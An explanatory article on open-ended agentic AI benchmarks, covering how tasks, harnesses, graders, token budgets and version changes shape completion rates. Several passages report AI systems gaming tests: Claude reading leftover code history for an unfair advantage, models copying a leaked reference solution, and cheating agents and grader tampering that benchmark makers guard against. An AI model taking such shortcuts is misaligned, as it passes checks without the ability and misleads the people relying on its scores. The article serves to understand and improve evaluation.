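# Open-ended agentic task benchmarks and what their completion rates mean

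## What an open-ended agentic benchmark is

An open-ended agentic benchmark is a test that gives an AI model a goal and a computer it can use in any way, then checks whether it reached the goal. The goal might be to fix a bug in a program, or to rerun the analysis behind a scientific paper and get the same results. AI companies usually publish the results as a single percentage, and often include it when announcing a new model as a sign of how much practical work the model can do.

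The model in such a test acts as an *agent*, which means it works in a loop in which it calls a tool (a command that lists files, say), sees the result and decides what to do next. A language model on its own only takes in and produces text, so the loop depends on software around the model called the *harness*, or in many papers the scaffold. The harness supplies the tools, the prompts and some form of memory, and it passes the model's actions to the *environment*, meaning the files, programs, machine resources and network access in which the agent works. When the agent stops, a *grader* checks whether it completed the task. The grader can be a set of automatic tests, a rubric, a second model or a person. The *completion rate* is the share of task attempts that the grader counts as successful.

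*ClawGym II* (2026), a paper on training agents, expresses the same idea in notation. A task is a pair (u, W₀), where u is the user's instruction and W₀ is the initial workspace, meaning the files, documents and running services the agent starts with. The agent alternates between observations and actions. This sequence is called the trajectory, and it produces a final workspace, W_T. Graders mostly check W_T, because the agent's own account of what it did may be wrong. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight. The outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

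### One task from start to finish

SWE-bench is a standard benchmark of this type for software engineering. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss open-source code. Users report bugs there in posts called issues, and programmers respond with pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

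A model gets the text of the issue, 195 words on average, and the whole repository as it stood before the fix, 438,000 lines on average. It has to change the code to resolve the issue, without seeing the tests used to grade the change. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of tests. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. The second set consists of regression tests, which pass both before and after the fix and are there to catch a change that breaks something else. Every test in both sets has to pass, so a nearly correct fix scores the same as no fix.

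Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) published full records of several runs in *SWE-agent*. One good example uses the repository of Pylint, a program that checks Python code for likely mistakes. Pylint can warn about reminders that programmers leave in comments, such as TODO, and its "notes" option lets the user choose which tags count as reminders. According to the bug report, Pylint ignores tags made up entirely of punctuation, such as "???".

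The agent first made a small file with two comments copied from the bug report, one tagged YES and one tagged ???. It ran Pylint on the file and reproduced the bug, getting a warning only for the YES line. It then searched the repository for "--notes", but the search program interpreted the term as a command-line option and returned an error. The agent wrote that it would put the term in quotation marks, but it repeated the command unchanged and got the same error. It then searched for "notes" and got 24 matches, nine of them in one file. It opened that file, scrolled down, and found the lines that build the pattern for spotting reminder tags.

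The fault was the `\b` at the end of the pattern, which matches only at a word boundary, where a letter or digit meets something that is neither. There is a boundary between "YES" and a colon but not between "???" and a colon, because both are punctuation, so the pattern never matched "???". The agent replaced `\b` with a condition that the next character not be a letter or digit, or that the text end there. It ran Pylint on its small file again, and both warnings appeared. It then deleted the file and submitted its change, thirteen commands after it started.

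The agent's change passed the hidden tests, so the task counts as completed. But it differs slightly from the fix that Pylint's own programmers wrote, which requires a colon, a space or the end of the text after the tag. A comment that starts with "YES" and a comma therefore triggers a warning under the agent's version but not under theirs. Both versions pass all the tests, and Yang and colleagues suspect that the agent's version could have side effects that the tests don't capture.

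In another of their records, the agent failed a task concerning SymPy, a program for algebra. It reproduced the bug, found the relevant code after several clumsy searches, and then scrolled through a very long file until it had used up the $4 that the researchers allowed for each task. Overall, the model GPT-4 Turbo in this harness passed 286 of the 2,294 tasks, a completion rate of 12.47%.

In a question-and-answer benchmark, by contrast, the model only reads a question and writes an answer, which the grader compares with a key. It has no files to look through, nothing to break, and no command output that might correct a wrong guess. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, contrast agentic tests with multiple-choice sets such as MMLU, where the score is the share of questions on which the model picks the right label. A wrong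 answer there affects only that question, whereas an agent's mistake at the fourth step can still be doing damage at the ninth. But the agent also gets chances to notice the mistake, as the Pylint agent eventually did with its search.

SWE-bench has been used to test models both with and without an agent setup, and its first results, in October 2023, came from models that weren't acting as agents. The best of them, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. It didn't search the code or run anything. A retrieval program picked out files that shared words with the issue and the model, given those files in its prompt, wrote its change in one go. The retrieval was poor. At one of the prompt lengths that Jimenez and colleagues tried, it missed every relevant file in almost half of the tasks. But giving Claude 2 exactly the right files only raised its score to 4.8%. GPT-4 Turbo resolved 1.31% of the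 tasks with retrieved files and, a few months later, 12.47% of the same tasks as an agent, which is more than nine times as many.

Scores rose quickly after that. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers had checked by hand. By February 2026 the best score on it was 80.9%, though this isn't directly comparable with Claude 2's 1.96%, which came from a different set of tasks. That month OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified after an audit found faulty tests and signs that models had seen the answers in training. Epoch AI, a research organisation, now labels the *SWE-bench Verified* entry on its site "Flawed".

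### How open is open-ended?

People use "open-ended" for at least three different situations, and a completion rate means something different in each.

In the Pylint task, the goal and the test of success were fixed, and only the method was open. Such a task can still allow many different approaches. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a task in which Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude can rewrite the code in any way it finds, but it doesn't decide what counts as an improvement.

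Sometimes the goal itself is underspecified. *Forage V2* (2026), a paper on agents that collect information, gives the example of an agent told to find all the proteins associated with a disease. The agent isn't told how many there are, so it also has to work out when its list is complete. The paper calls the typical failure "denominator blindness". An agent may search competently, find forty proteins out of two hundred, take forty for the total, and report that it has finished.

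Sometimes the agent also has to choose the goal. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes an agent that is instructed to propose its own task when the user gives none, and that may change or replace a task the user does give. Among humans, choosing goals is senior work, such as deciding what a team should build next quarter, which is Anthropic's example. Anthropic reports that Claude still falls well short of people in judging which goals to pursue.

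Most benchmarks fix the goal and leave only the method open. Zhu and colleagues, who examined 17 widely used agentic benchmarks, describe grading as comparing the agent's final outcome with a known correct outcome, which someone must have settled beforehand. *Forage V2* goes further and classes benchmarks in general as closed-world tasks for this reason. Automatic grading seems to make this unavoidable, because a grader needs a criterion, and once a benchmark's makers have written one down, the goal is no longer very open, even if the agent gets only a vague version of it.

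Newer benchmarks require agents to find out more during the task. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey, calls this "work openness". Early research mostly used tasks in which the relevant objects, rules and people were clear from the start. In Workspace-Bench, the agent has to work out which files matter and how they depend on one another. In EntCollabBench, the instructions describe a business goal, and agents with access to different departments' tools must infer who is responsible for each step. This makes the tasks harder and more like office work, but the agents still don't choose their own goals.

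A project that its makers call open-ended research can still have a fixed goal. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude-based agents worked on an unsolved problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but humans had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric. By the distinctions above, the goal was fixed, though the method was unusually free. Anthropic's session success rate, the share of real working sessions with Claude that a judging model counts as successful, does include sessions with vaguer goals, but those sessions are ordinary work and not a benchmark.

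### What stands between a model and its score

A pass is only worth something if it is evidence of ability. Zhu and colleagues split this requirement into two conditions. *Task validity* means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability that the benchmark's makers want to measure. *Outcome validity* means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent did in fact complete the task. Together they form a chain:

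has the ability ⇔ can complete the task

completed the task ⇔ the grader reports success

Each link can produce false passes and false failures. An agent without the ability can pass a task by using a shortcut, and an agent with the ability will fail if the task is impossible. Tests can also be too weak to catch a wrong fix, or so specific that they reject a correct one.

An agent can pass a benchmark's tasks without having the skills they are meant to test. In τ-bench, agents handle customer requests such as changes to airline bookings. Some requests are deliberately impossible, like changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse them. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that returned an empty response to every request. The grader counted these responses as successes on the impossible requests, so the agent completed 38% of the tasks, more than an agent running on OpenAI's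 GPT-4o, even though it couldn't look up a booking or interpret a ticket rule. The researchers assessed ten popular benchmarks in detail and found flaws in task validity in seven and flaws in outcome validity in seven.

A model's completion rate depends partly on choices made by the people who build and run the benchmark. They pick the tasks, and easier tasks give a higher rate. They decide which tools the agent gets and how much it may spend, which is why Anthropic holds that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together. They also write the grader and decide whether partial work earns credit.

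A benchmark's makers also need a policy on cheating. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the history of code changes left over from earlier attempts. The makers might fail such a run, throw it out, or count it as a success because they didn't check for cheating.

The last choice is how to average the results. Agents don't behave the same way every time, so the makers can run each task once or many times. With many runs, they can report how often the agent succeeds on a single attempt or how often it succeeds on every attempt in a series. An agent that completes a task on 75% of attempts will complete it three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

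## How the tasks and their environments are built

Benchmark makers want tasks that resemble real work and that a program can grade. Most real work doesn't come with automatic tests, so they either look for work that does or get people to write the tests, and both approaches have drawbacks.

### Where the tasks come from

The history of existing software is the easiest place to find ready-made tests, and Jimenez and colleagues took the tasks for SWE-bench from it. SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, draws on pairs of consecutive commits (saved changes to a project's code). According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, engineers first got each project running with all the software it depends on. The makers then kept changes that fixed a bug or added a feature, and checked them with the same two kinds of tests as in SWE-bench. The resulting benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories.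 The original programmers' fixes average 107 lines of code across about four files.

Programmers wrote the tests in mined tasks with their own fix in mind, not to grade other solutions, so the tests may check details that the bug report never mentions. Other benchmarks often discard such vague tasks. Scale Labs kept them and had experts write a problem statement and a list of requirements for each. These additions make the tasks fairer, but they also give the agent information that a programmer on the job might have had to find. If the repository is public, the fix is too, so it may have been in a model's training data.

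Terminal-Bench, led by Stanford University and the Laude Institute, asks people to write tasks from scratch for an agent that works through a command line, so the tasks aren't limited to what programmers happened to test. The 80 tasks in its first release, in May 2025, included configuring networks and playing games, and in version 3.0 an agent may have to produce a circuit design or a musical score. Writing tasks this way is labour-intensive, and the 74 tasks in version 3.0 took more than 100 contributors and reviewers to produce. Before accepting a task, the team tests it with a frontier model, an "oracle" agent that submits the known solution, and an agent that tries to cheat.

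Terminal-Bench-Science applies the same method to research. Scientists propose computing jobs from their own work, such as reconstructing an image or calibrating a sensor, and turn them into tasks. Reviewers approved 464 of 920 proposals. Contributors submitted 386 finished tasks, and version 0.1 includes 70 of them. Some fields have few tasks, with only two in chemistry compared with eight in biology. The benchmark also leaves out choosing research questions and interpreting results, which its makers want to keep for human scientists.

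The reviewers also rejected tasks that current frontier systems could already solve easily. Claude Opus 5's 30.0%, the best result at launch, is therefore closer to a measure of how far the model gets on work chosen for being difficult than an estimate of how much scientific computing it can do. Such a score can also rise fast, since many of the tasks may have been only slightly too hard for models when the reviewers chose them. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page, which also lists results from other benchmarks, now puts GPT-6 Astra at 68.1% on Terminal-Bench-Science.

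Some benchmarks require agents to write a whole program. *SWE-AGI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 22 specifications, mostly for file formats, programming languages and network protocols, and requires working software that follows them. Each program needs between 1,000 and 10,000 lines of core code, which the researchers equate to weeks or months of work for an experienced developer. A published standard is a good basis for a task because it already defines correct behavior in detail.

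Well-known standards have well-known implementations, which a model could reproduce from memory. Zhang and colleagues therefore require the agent to write in MoonBit, a new programming language with little public code. This makes copying harder, though a model could presumably still translate the design of a parser it remembers from another language. The score also partly measures how well the agent learns an unfamiliar language. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 19 of the 22 tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 15. Each task is worth 4.5 percentage points.

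Unlike SWE-AGI, SlopCodeBench does not fix the names and types of the program's main functions in advance. It specifies only the commands or web requests the program accepts and the output it returns, and the agent decides how to organise the code. Each of the 36 problems comes in stages, 196 in total, so the agent's early decisions affect its later work. In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files for text, then has to extend it to recognise patterns in the structure of the code, and later to repair what it finds. Snorkel AI, which supports the benchmark, argues that prescribing functions would hide what the benchmark is supposed to measure, which is whether early design choices help or hurt later.

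Mistakes carry over to later stages. When a stage counts as passed only if all the stages before it also pass, the highest-scoring run, by GPT-6 Astra, passed 16.3% of stages. The same run passed 31.6% when each stage was judged only on its own tests.

### The parts of a task

One SWE-AGI task is to write a C parser, a program that reads code in the C programming language and works out its structure. The agent gets a text file that sets out the goal, the rules the parser must follow and how to run the tests, along with a folder of reference documents. Another file declares the functions the agent must write. One function takes C code and returns the parsed program, and another converts the result into a fixed format so the tests can compare it with the right answer. If the agent departs from these declarations, the code won't compile.

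The agent also gets about 10% of the tests, which it can run any number of times. The other tests are hidden and decide the result. The agent submits its program, learns whether the hidden tests pass, and can keep working and submit again if they don't. As in SWE-bench, one failed test means a failed task, which is a harsh rule for software of this size. Kimi K2.5 passed 92.0% of the tests for the six easiest programs but completed only two of the six tasks.

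The visible tests help the agent because they show how the makers interpret the specification. SlopCodeBench has no visible tests, so the agent sees a few examples in the specification and has to think of the edge cases itself, which Snorkel AI regards as part of the skill.

Permissions are the rules on what the agent may do. In SWE-AGI, it may edit files, run commands and search the web. Terminal-Bench has also allowed full internet access since version 3.0, because its team believes agents show their abilities best with all their tools. The team tells agents not to look for solutions to the specific task, and calls this instruction "surprisingly effective".

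Each Terminal-Bench task runs in a container, a sealed package of files and programs that behaves much the same on any machine, so every model starts from the same state. Each task also has a reference solution, written by a person, which the agent isn't supposed to see. The makers run this solution through the grader, and if it fails, something is wrong with the task. If it passes, the task can be solved, but the grader might still reject a different correct solution.

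The tests have to stay out of the agent's reach while it works. Harbor, the software that runs Terminal-Bench tasks, copies them in only when grading begins. Version 3.0 also grades in a second container, which receives only the files the agent produced, so the agent can't tamper with the grader from inside its own container. The team keeps those files so it can regrade them if it later finds a mistake in the tests.

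### How a task breaks

If no agent can solve a task, it may be very hard or it may be impossible. Harbor-Index is a collection of difficult tasks from 54 existing benchmarks, and its developers had to tell these cases apart. They started with 6,627 candidates and kept the 1,311 that frontier agents solved in at most 6 of 18 attempts. An AI auditor that could read the tests and the agents' attempts cut these to 307, which human reviewers then checked. Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index* reports that roughly a third of the hardest candidates were broken. Anyone who builds a hard benchmark by keeping only the tasks with the lowest pass rates will therefore include many broken tasks.

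The instruction and the tests often disagree. The instruction for a database task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 specified a PostgreSQL query, but the tests required Spark SQL, a different dialect, so an agent that followed the instruction failed. In a milder version of this fault, the tests for some SWE-Bench Pro tasks require exact labels or log messages that the instruction never gives.

A faulty environment can also make a task fail. In one task from the GAIA2 benchmark, a background program that was supposed to trigger simulated events never did, so every attempt ran out of time whatever the agent tried. Working tasks can also break later, because containers with internet access may rely on outside software or websites that change. Terminal-Bench (2026) found nine such tasks during preparation of version 2.1. Another eight didn't allow enough time or computing power for at least one valid approach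 to finish reliably.

All of these faults break task validity because an agent with the right ability can't pass. A solution the agent can find also breaks validity, because it lets an agent pass without the ability. FeatureBench's agent container accidentally included an untouched copy of the reference solution. Stronger models found and copied it, so the fault rewarded skill at searching a file system. Solutions on the open web cause the same problem, and they can also end up in a model's training data. Terminal-Bench puts a marker string in its files to ask AI companies to leave them out of training, but companies can ignore it.

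Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, measured how much such faults matter. They found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 (31%) and compared the scores of 19 agents before and after the repairs. Scores rose by as much as 12 percentage points, but the order of the agents hardly changed (rank correlation 0.958, where 1 means an identical order). The faulty version therefore still ranked the agents fairly well, but it was a much worse measure of how many of the tasks an agent could do, which is what people usually take a completion rate to mean.

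### What SWE-Bench Pro's three sets protect against

SWE-Bench Pro divides its 1,865 tasks into a public set of 731, a private set of 276 and a held-out set of 858.

Anyone can run the public tasks and inspect them for faults, so outsiders don't have to take the scores on trust. However, models could also be trained on the answers. To reduce this risk, Scale Labs chose code under copyleft licences such as the GPL, which generally require people who distribute software built on the code to share their own code on the same terms. Scale Labs hopes AI companies will avoid such code for legal reasons. The licences may well discourage companies from training on the code, but they don't prevent it.

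The private tasks come from 18 startup codebases that have never been public, so a model is unlikely to have seen them in training. In the 2025 results, GPT-5 scored 23.1% on the public set and 14.9% on the private one, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% and 17.8%. Scale Labs treats the private scores as a more realistic measure of how well models handle unfamiliar code. That could be right, but the startups' code may also be harder to work on. Scale Labs found that every model scored below 10% on some repositories, while certain models scored above 50% on others. Because scores vary so much between repositories, a gap of five or eight points between the two sets isn't good evidence of memorisation.

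The held-out tasks also use public code, from a separate group of copyleft repositories, so they protect against training on the code no better than the public tasks do. They do protect against tuning, because developers can't adjust a model or harness to tasks they've never seen. If scores rose on the public set but stayed flat on the held-out one, that would suggest the gains came from tuning to the benchmark and not from better programming. This comparison would be useful now, because the top score on Scale Labs' leaderboard has risen from about 23% to 61.5%, partly with a different harness. But Scale Labs keeps the held-out set for internal evaluation and future analysis and doesn't plan to publish the results on its public leaderboards.

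A fixed split between public and private tasks also becomes less useful as people study the public tasks and post solutions. Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, uses a rotating set of tasks instead. Its makers move private tasks into the public set about every six months and retire old public ones, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. They base the official leaderboard on tasks that are still private.

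### Terminal-Bench 4.0 and the meaning of a version number

The Terminal-Bench team reported in *Terminal-Bench* (2026) that frontier models scored below 65% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. By October 2026, the best score on the repaired version 2.1 was 87.64%, according to the *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page of Vals AI, which runs benchmarks independently. Vals AI had by then stopped testing new models on that version. The Terminal-Bench team released version 3.0, a new and harder set of 74 tasks, in July 2026 and version 4.0 in August.

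Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, all from version 3.0. The Terminal-Bench team removed eight tasks: two were saturated, two had public solutions, two made models refuse, and two had quality or compatibility problems that the team couldn't resolve. It also fixed 19 of the remaining tasks (Snorkel AI counts 20). Every task now has an eight-hour time limit. The team chose this limit after running the tasks with far more time and computing power than they needed, a method taken from an earlier experiment on hardware.

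The team defines a task as saturated when every class of model in every family of the latest generation solves it in five out of five attempts. In OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, for example, Luna would have to succeed every time, as would the stronger Sol. A task that all the best models always solve therefore stays in the benchmark as long as a weaker one sometimes fails, because it still separates those models.

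Removing saturated tasks lowers a model's score even though the model has not changed, because the average no longer includes some of the tasks it does well. Suppose a model completes 25 of 74 tasks, or 33.8%. If the benchmark's makers remove two tasks that it always completes, its score falls to 23 of 72, or 31.9%. In general, if a model completes a share s of N tasks, removing m tasks that it always completes changes its score to (sN − m)/(N − m). This is lower than s unless the model already completed every task. Replacing most of a benchmark with harder tasks has the same effect on a larger scale, as the scores of five models on successive versions show.

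| Model | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20.8% | 21.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 14.3% | 17.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 14.6% | 12.4% |

The first two columns come from the Terminal-Bench team and the last from Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* page. Fable 5's score fell 50 points between versions 2.1 and 3.0. It then rose almost 11 points with version 4.0, so other changes must have outweighed the effect of removing the saturated tasks.

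Removing eight tasks explains only part of the rise in Fable 5's score to 44.5%. Its score on version 3.0 works out at 25 of 74 tasks. Even if it had failed all eight tasks the team removed, 25 of the remaining 66 would be only 37.9%. The rest of the rise probably comes from the repaired tasks, the new limits on time and computing power, or chance variation between runs (Snorkel AI gives a margin of 3.8 points either way).

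To make such changes easier to follow, the Terminal-Bench team now gives each part of the version number a meaning. A change in the first number means that the tasks, tools or resources have changed and people have to rerun their agents. A change in the second means that only the grading has changed, so they can regrade the saved work. If only the third has changed, as with a documentation fix, they can reuse the old results. Version 4.0 got a new first number because its time limits and set of tasks changed. Earlier versions didn't follow this rule. Version 2.1 had rewritten instructions and different resources, so under the current rule it would get a new first number.

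Terminal-Bench's instructions for running the benchmark now use version 4.1. By the team's rule, it should differ from 4.0 only in grading. Snorkel AI lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 64.8% on version 4.0 and 65.8% on 4.1, a difference well within the 3.1-point margin it gives for the 4.0 score.

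## What the harness, the token budget and the hardware do to the score

The same model can get very different scores on the same tasks. In September 2026, on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the nonprofit ARC Prize published two scores for it on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, 62.7% and 99.9%. The main difference between the two runs was the harness.

### One model, two harnesses

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the benchmark as a set of turn-based games without instructions. The agent must learn by trial what its actions do and what counts as winning. The score depends both on completion and on how many actions the agent needs compared with people. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set each level's baseline at the median number of actions among those who completed it.

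ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for two harnesses at six reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model thinks before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (nearest $1,000) | Cost, Provider Adapter (nearest $1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
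| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The harnesses differ in what the model retains from one action to the next. With the Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its reasoning, which ARC Prize can't see. When the record grows too long, the software replaces the older parts with a summary, a step called compaction.

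OpenAI had described the effect of these two features in July on its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. It could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

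Better memory also made Astra more efficient. Across the 167 combinations of game and reasoning setting that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast with the Provider Adapter. With reasoning effort set to "none", there should be little reasoning to preserve, yet Astra still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, so much of the benefit may come from keeping a fuller record of the game. Small differences in the table probably mean little, because ARC Prize runs each setting only once. All twelve runs also exceeded the $10,000-per-run cap in ARC Prize's testing policy.

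ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies through the same minimal interface, and believes a future system with general, human-like intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. It uses the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the memory features its own company designed for it. The Provider Adapter score is closer to the performance customers get, since OpenAI uses the same features in its products.

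News reports soon blurred the distinction by comparing the 99.9% in OpenAI's launch post with the 7.8% that Sol had scored on the Standard harness. TNW, which had printed this comparison itself, later corrected it in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On the Standard harness, the improvement from Sol to Astra was 55 points, from 7.8% to 62.7%. With OpenAI's preferred settings it was roughly 62 points, from 38.3% to 99.9%, although those two scores come from different sets of games. Astra is much better than Sol either way, but the mixed comparison makes the improvement look like 92 points.

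### What a larger token budget buys

A *token budget* is the total amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt. Agents use it up quickly because the model rereads the record of its earlier work each time it acts. If the record is 100,000 tokens long, ten more actions use at least a million tokens.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has studied how much the token budget affects scores. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. All six ran in the same simple harness, which used compaction once the record passed 130,000 tokens.

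The models attempted five benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro test software work. FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems that the model answers by submitting a program. Humanity's Last Exam contains expert questions from many fields, and HealthBench contains medical conversations that a judging model grades against doctors' rubrics. The researchers used at most 100 tasks from each benchmark and ran every model ten times on each task, five with feedback on its answers and five without.

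They also drew on earlier AISI results from two cybersecurity benchmarks. Ten models had attempted the first, a suite of 71 "capture-the-flag" tasks in which the agent breaks into a system to find hidden text. Five had attempted the second, The Last Ones, which is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

For each benchmark, the researchers plotted a cumulative success curve, which gives the score as a function of the tokens used:

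S(t) = (1/N) × Σ sᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ t)

Here N is the number of attempts, sᵢ is the final score of attempt i (1 for success and 0 for failure on most of the benchmarks), and κᵢ is the number of tokens the attempt had used when it first reached that score. 1(κᵢ ≤ t) is 1 if the attempt reached its final score within t tokens and 0 otherwise. Suppose an agent makes five attempts, of which three succeed, after 0.4 million, 2 million and 6 million tokens, and two fail. Then S is 20% at 1 million tokens, 40% at 5 million and 60% at 10 million. An evaluation with a fixed token budget reports S at only one value of t.

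McFadyen and colleagues compared the score at their largest budget with the score at the budget that published evaluations typically allow. Where typical budgets covered a range, they used the top of the range for the comparison.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 points |
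| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | +0.3 points |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure is the least certain. The researchers had only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points is between one and two extra problems per run, and they give a margin of 11 points either way. The HealthBench result shows that a small typical budget doesn't always lower the score. The models had no tools on that benchmark, so they couldn't test an answer and correct it. AISI suspects that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. But the models also had no tools on Humanity's Last Exam, and their scores rose a lot, so this can't be the whole explanation.

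AISI's own summary, *More compute, more capability*, gives a much larger figure for software tasks. It reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%, but doesn't specify whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. If the starting score were 50%, a relative increase of 25% would bring it to 62.5%, while an increase of 25 points would bring it to 75%.

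The summary and the study don't conflict, because they start from different budgets. Published Terminal-Bench evaluations usually limit the agent's time to between 10 minutes and 3.3 hours, depending on the task. McFadyen and colleagues converted these limits into tokens by checking how many their own agents had used by then. They counted gains only from the highest figure, so the +1.3 points cover the increase from 7.3 million to 10 million tokens. For SWE-Bench Pro they started at 16 million, beyond where the summary's comparison ends. Most of the improvement evidently comes at smaller budgets. The median time limit on Terminal-Bench is only 15 minutes, so the +1.3 points may well understate how much the usual limits lower agents' scores.

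All six models were also still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens, by more than one point per tenfold increase in tokens. All ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million. AISI reports that no model could complete The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

Longer tasks generally need larger token budgets. AISI found that, on cybersecurity and software tasks, agents use thousands of tokens on tasks that take a person a minute, millions on tasks that take an hour and billions on tasks that take a week. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. If an agent fails mainly on those, the cause may be the budget rather than a lack of ability.

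Readers often can't tell which budget applied. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 published sources of scores on these benchmarks, including company announcements and leaderboards. Of these, 69% gave no token limit and 77% gave no time limit.

### More than one submission

Most benchmarks let an agent submit its work once. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions in a single attempt, though they stopped an agent that kept submitting essentially the same answer. In one condition, the agent learned only that the system had saved its answer. In the other, it learned whether the answer was correct, and the attempt ended at the first correct one. (On HealthBench, it learned how many points it had earned.)

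Resubmitting raised scores by 10.4 points on Terminal-Bench and 14.4 points on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with the first submission alone. These gains partly overlap with those from larger budgets, so adding the two together would count some of the improvement twice. An agent can often submit several times within an ordinary budget, and on SWE-Bench Pro 90% of the gain came within three or four submissions.

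Feedback made the biggest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmitting added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, resubmitting added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On Terminal-Bench it added 12.4 and 8.4, but feedback had no statistically significant effect there on whether agents eventually succeeded. Agents with feedback did get most of their gain by the fifth submission, compared with the fourteenth for agents without it.

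Even without feedback, an attempt counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct. This is generous, because a programmer who receives four different fixes for a bug still has to find out which one works. When the researchers credited only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. On SWE-Bench Pro, models tended to keep a correct answer once they found it.

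Giving an agent feedback from the grader is realistic when the work comes with a reliable check, as with formal proofs, which a computer can verify, but less realistic when the check is a set of hidden tests for a bug that nobody has fixed yet. A score obtained with feedback from the grader measures how well the agent searches when an external check identifies the right answer.

An evaluator can also split one large budget among several separate attempts and count the task as solved if any of them succeeds. Replacing one long attempt with ten shorter ones raised the average score from 65.7% to 72.0% on Terminal-Bench and from 67.3% to 70.1% on SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models generally gained less from this. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on Terminal-Bench with ten short attempts, presumably because some tasks need more than a tenth of the budget.

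### Reach, efficiency and reliability

Two models can both have a 50% completion rate if one always solves the same half of the tasks and the other solves every task half the time. The first is more useful to somebody whose work resembles the tasks it can do, but the second may be more useful to somebody who can check the results and try again.

McFadyen and colleagues split the progress between model generations into three parts to show such differences. *Reach* is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two attempts, so one lucky success doesn't count. *Efficiency* is the number of output tokens the model needs for the tasks within its reach. *Reliability* is the share of attempts on those tasks that succeed.

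Reach improved on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which left out The Last Ones because it is a single task. Reliability improved on all but HealthBench. Efficiency improved on four, with no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

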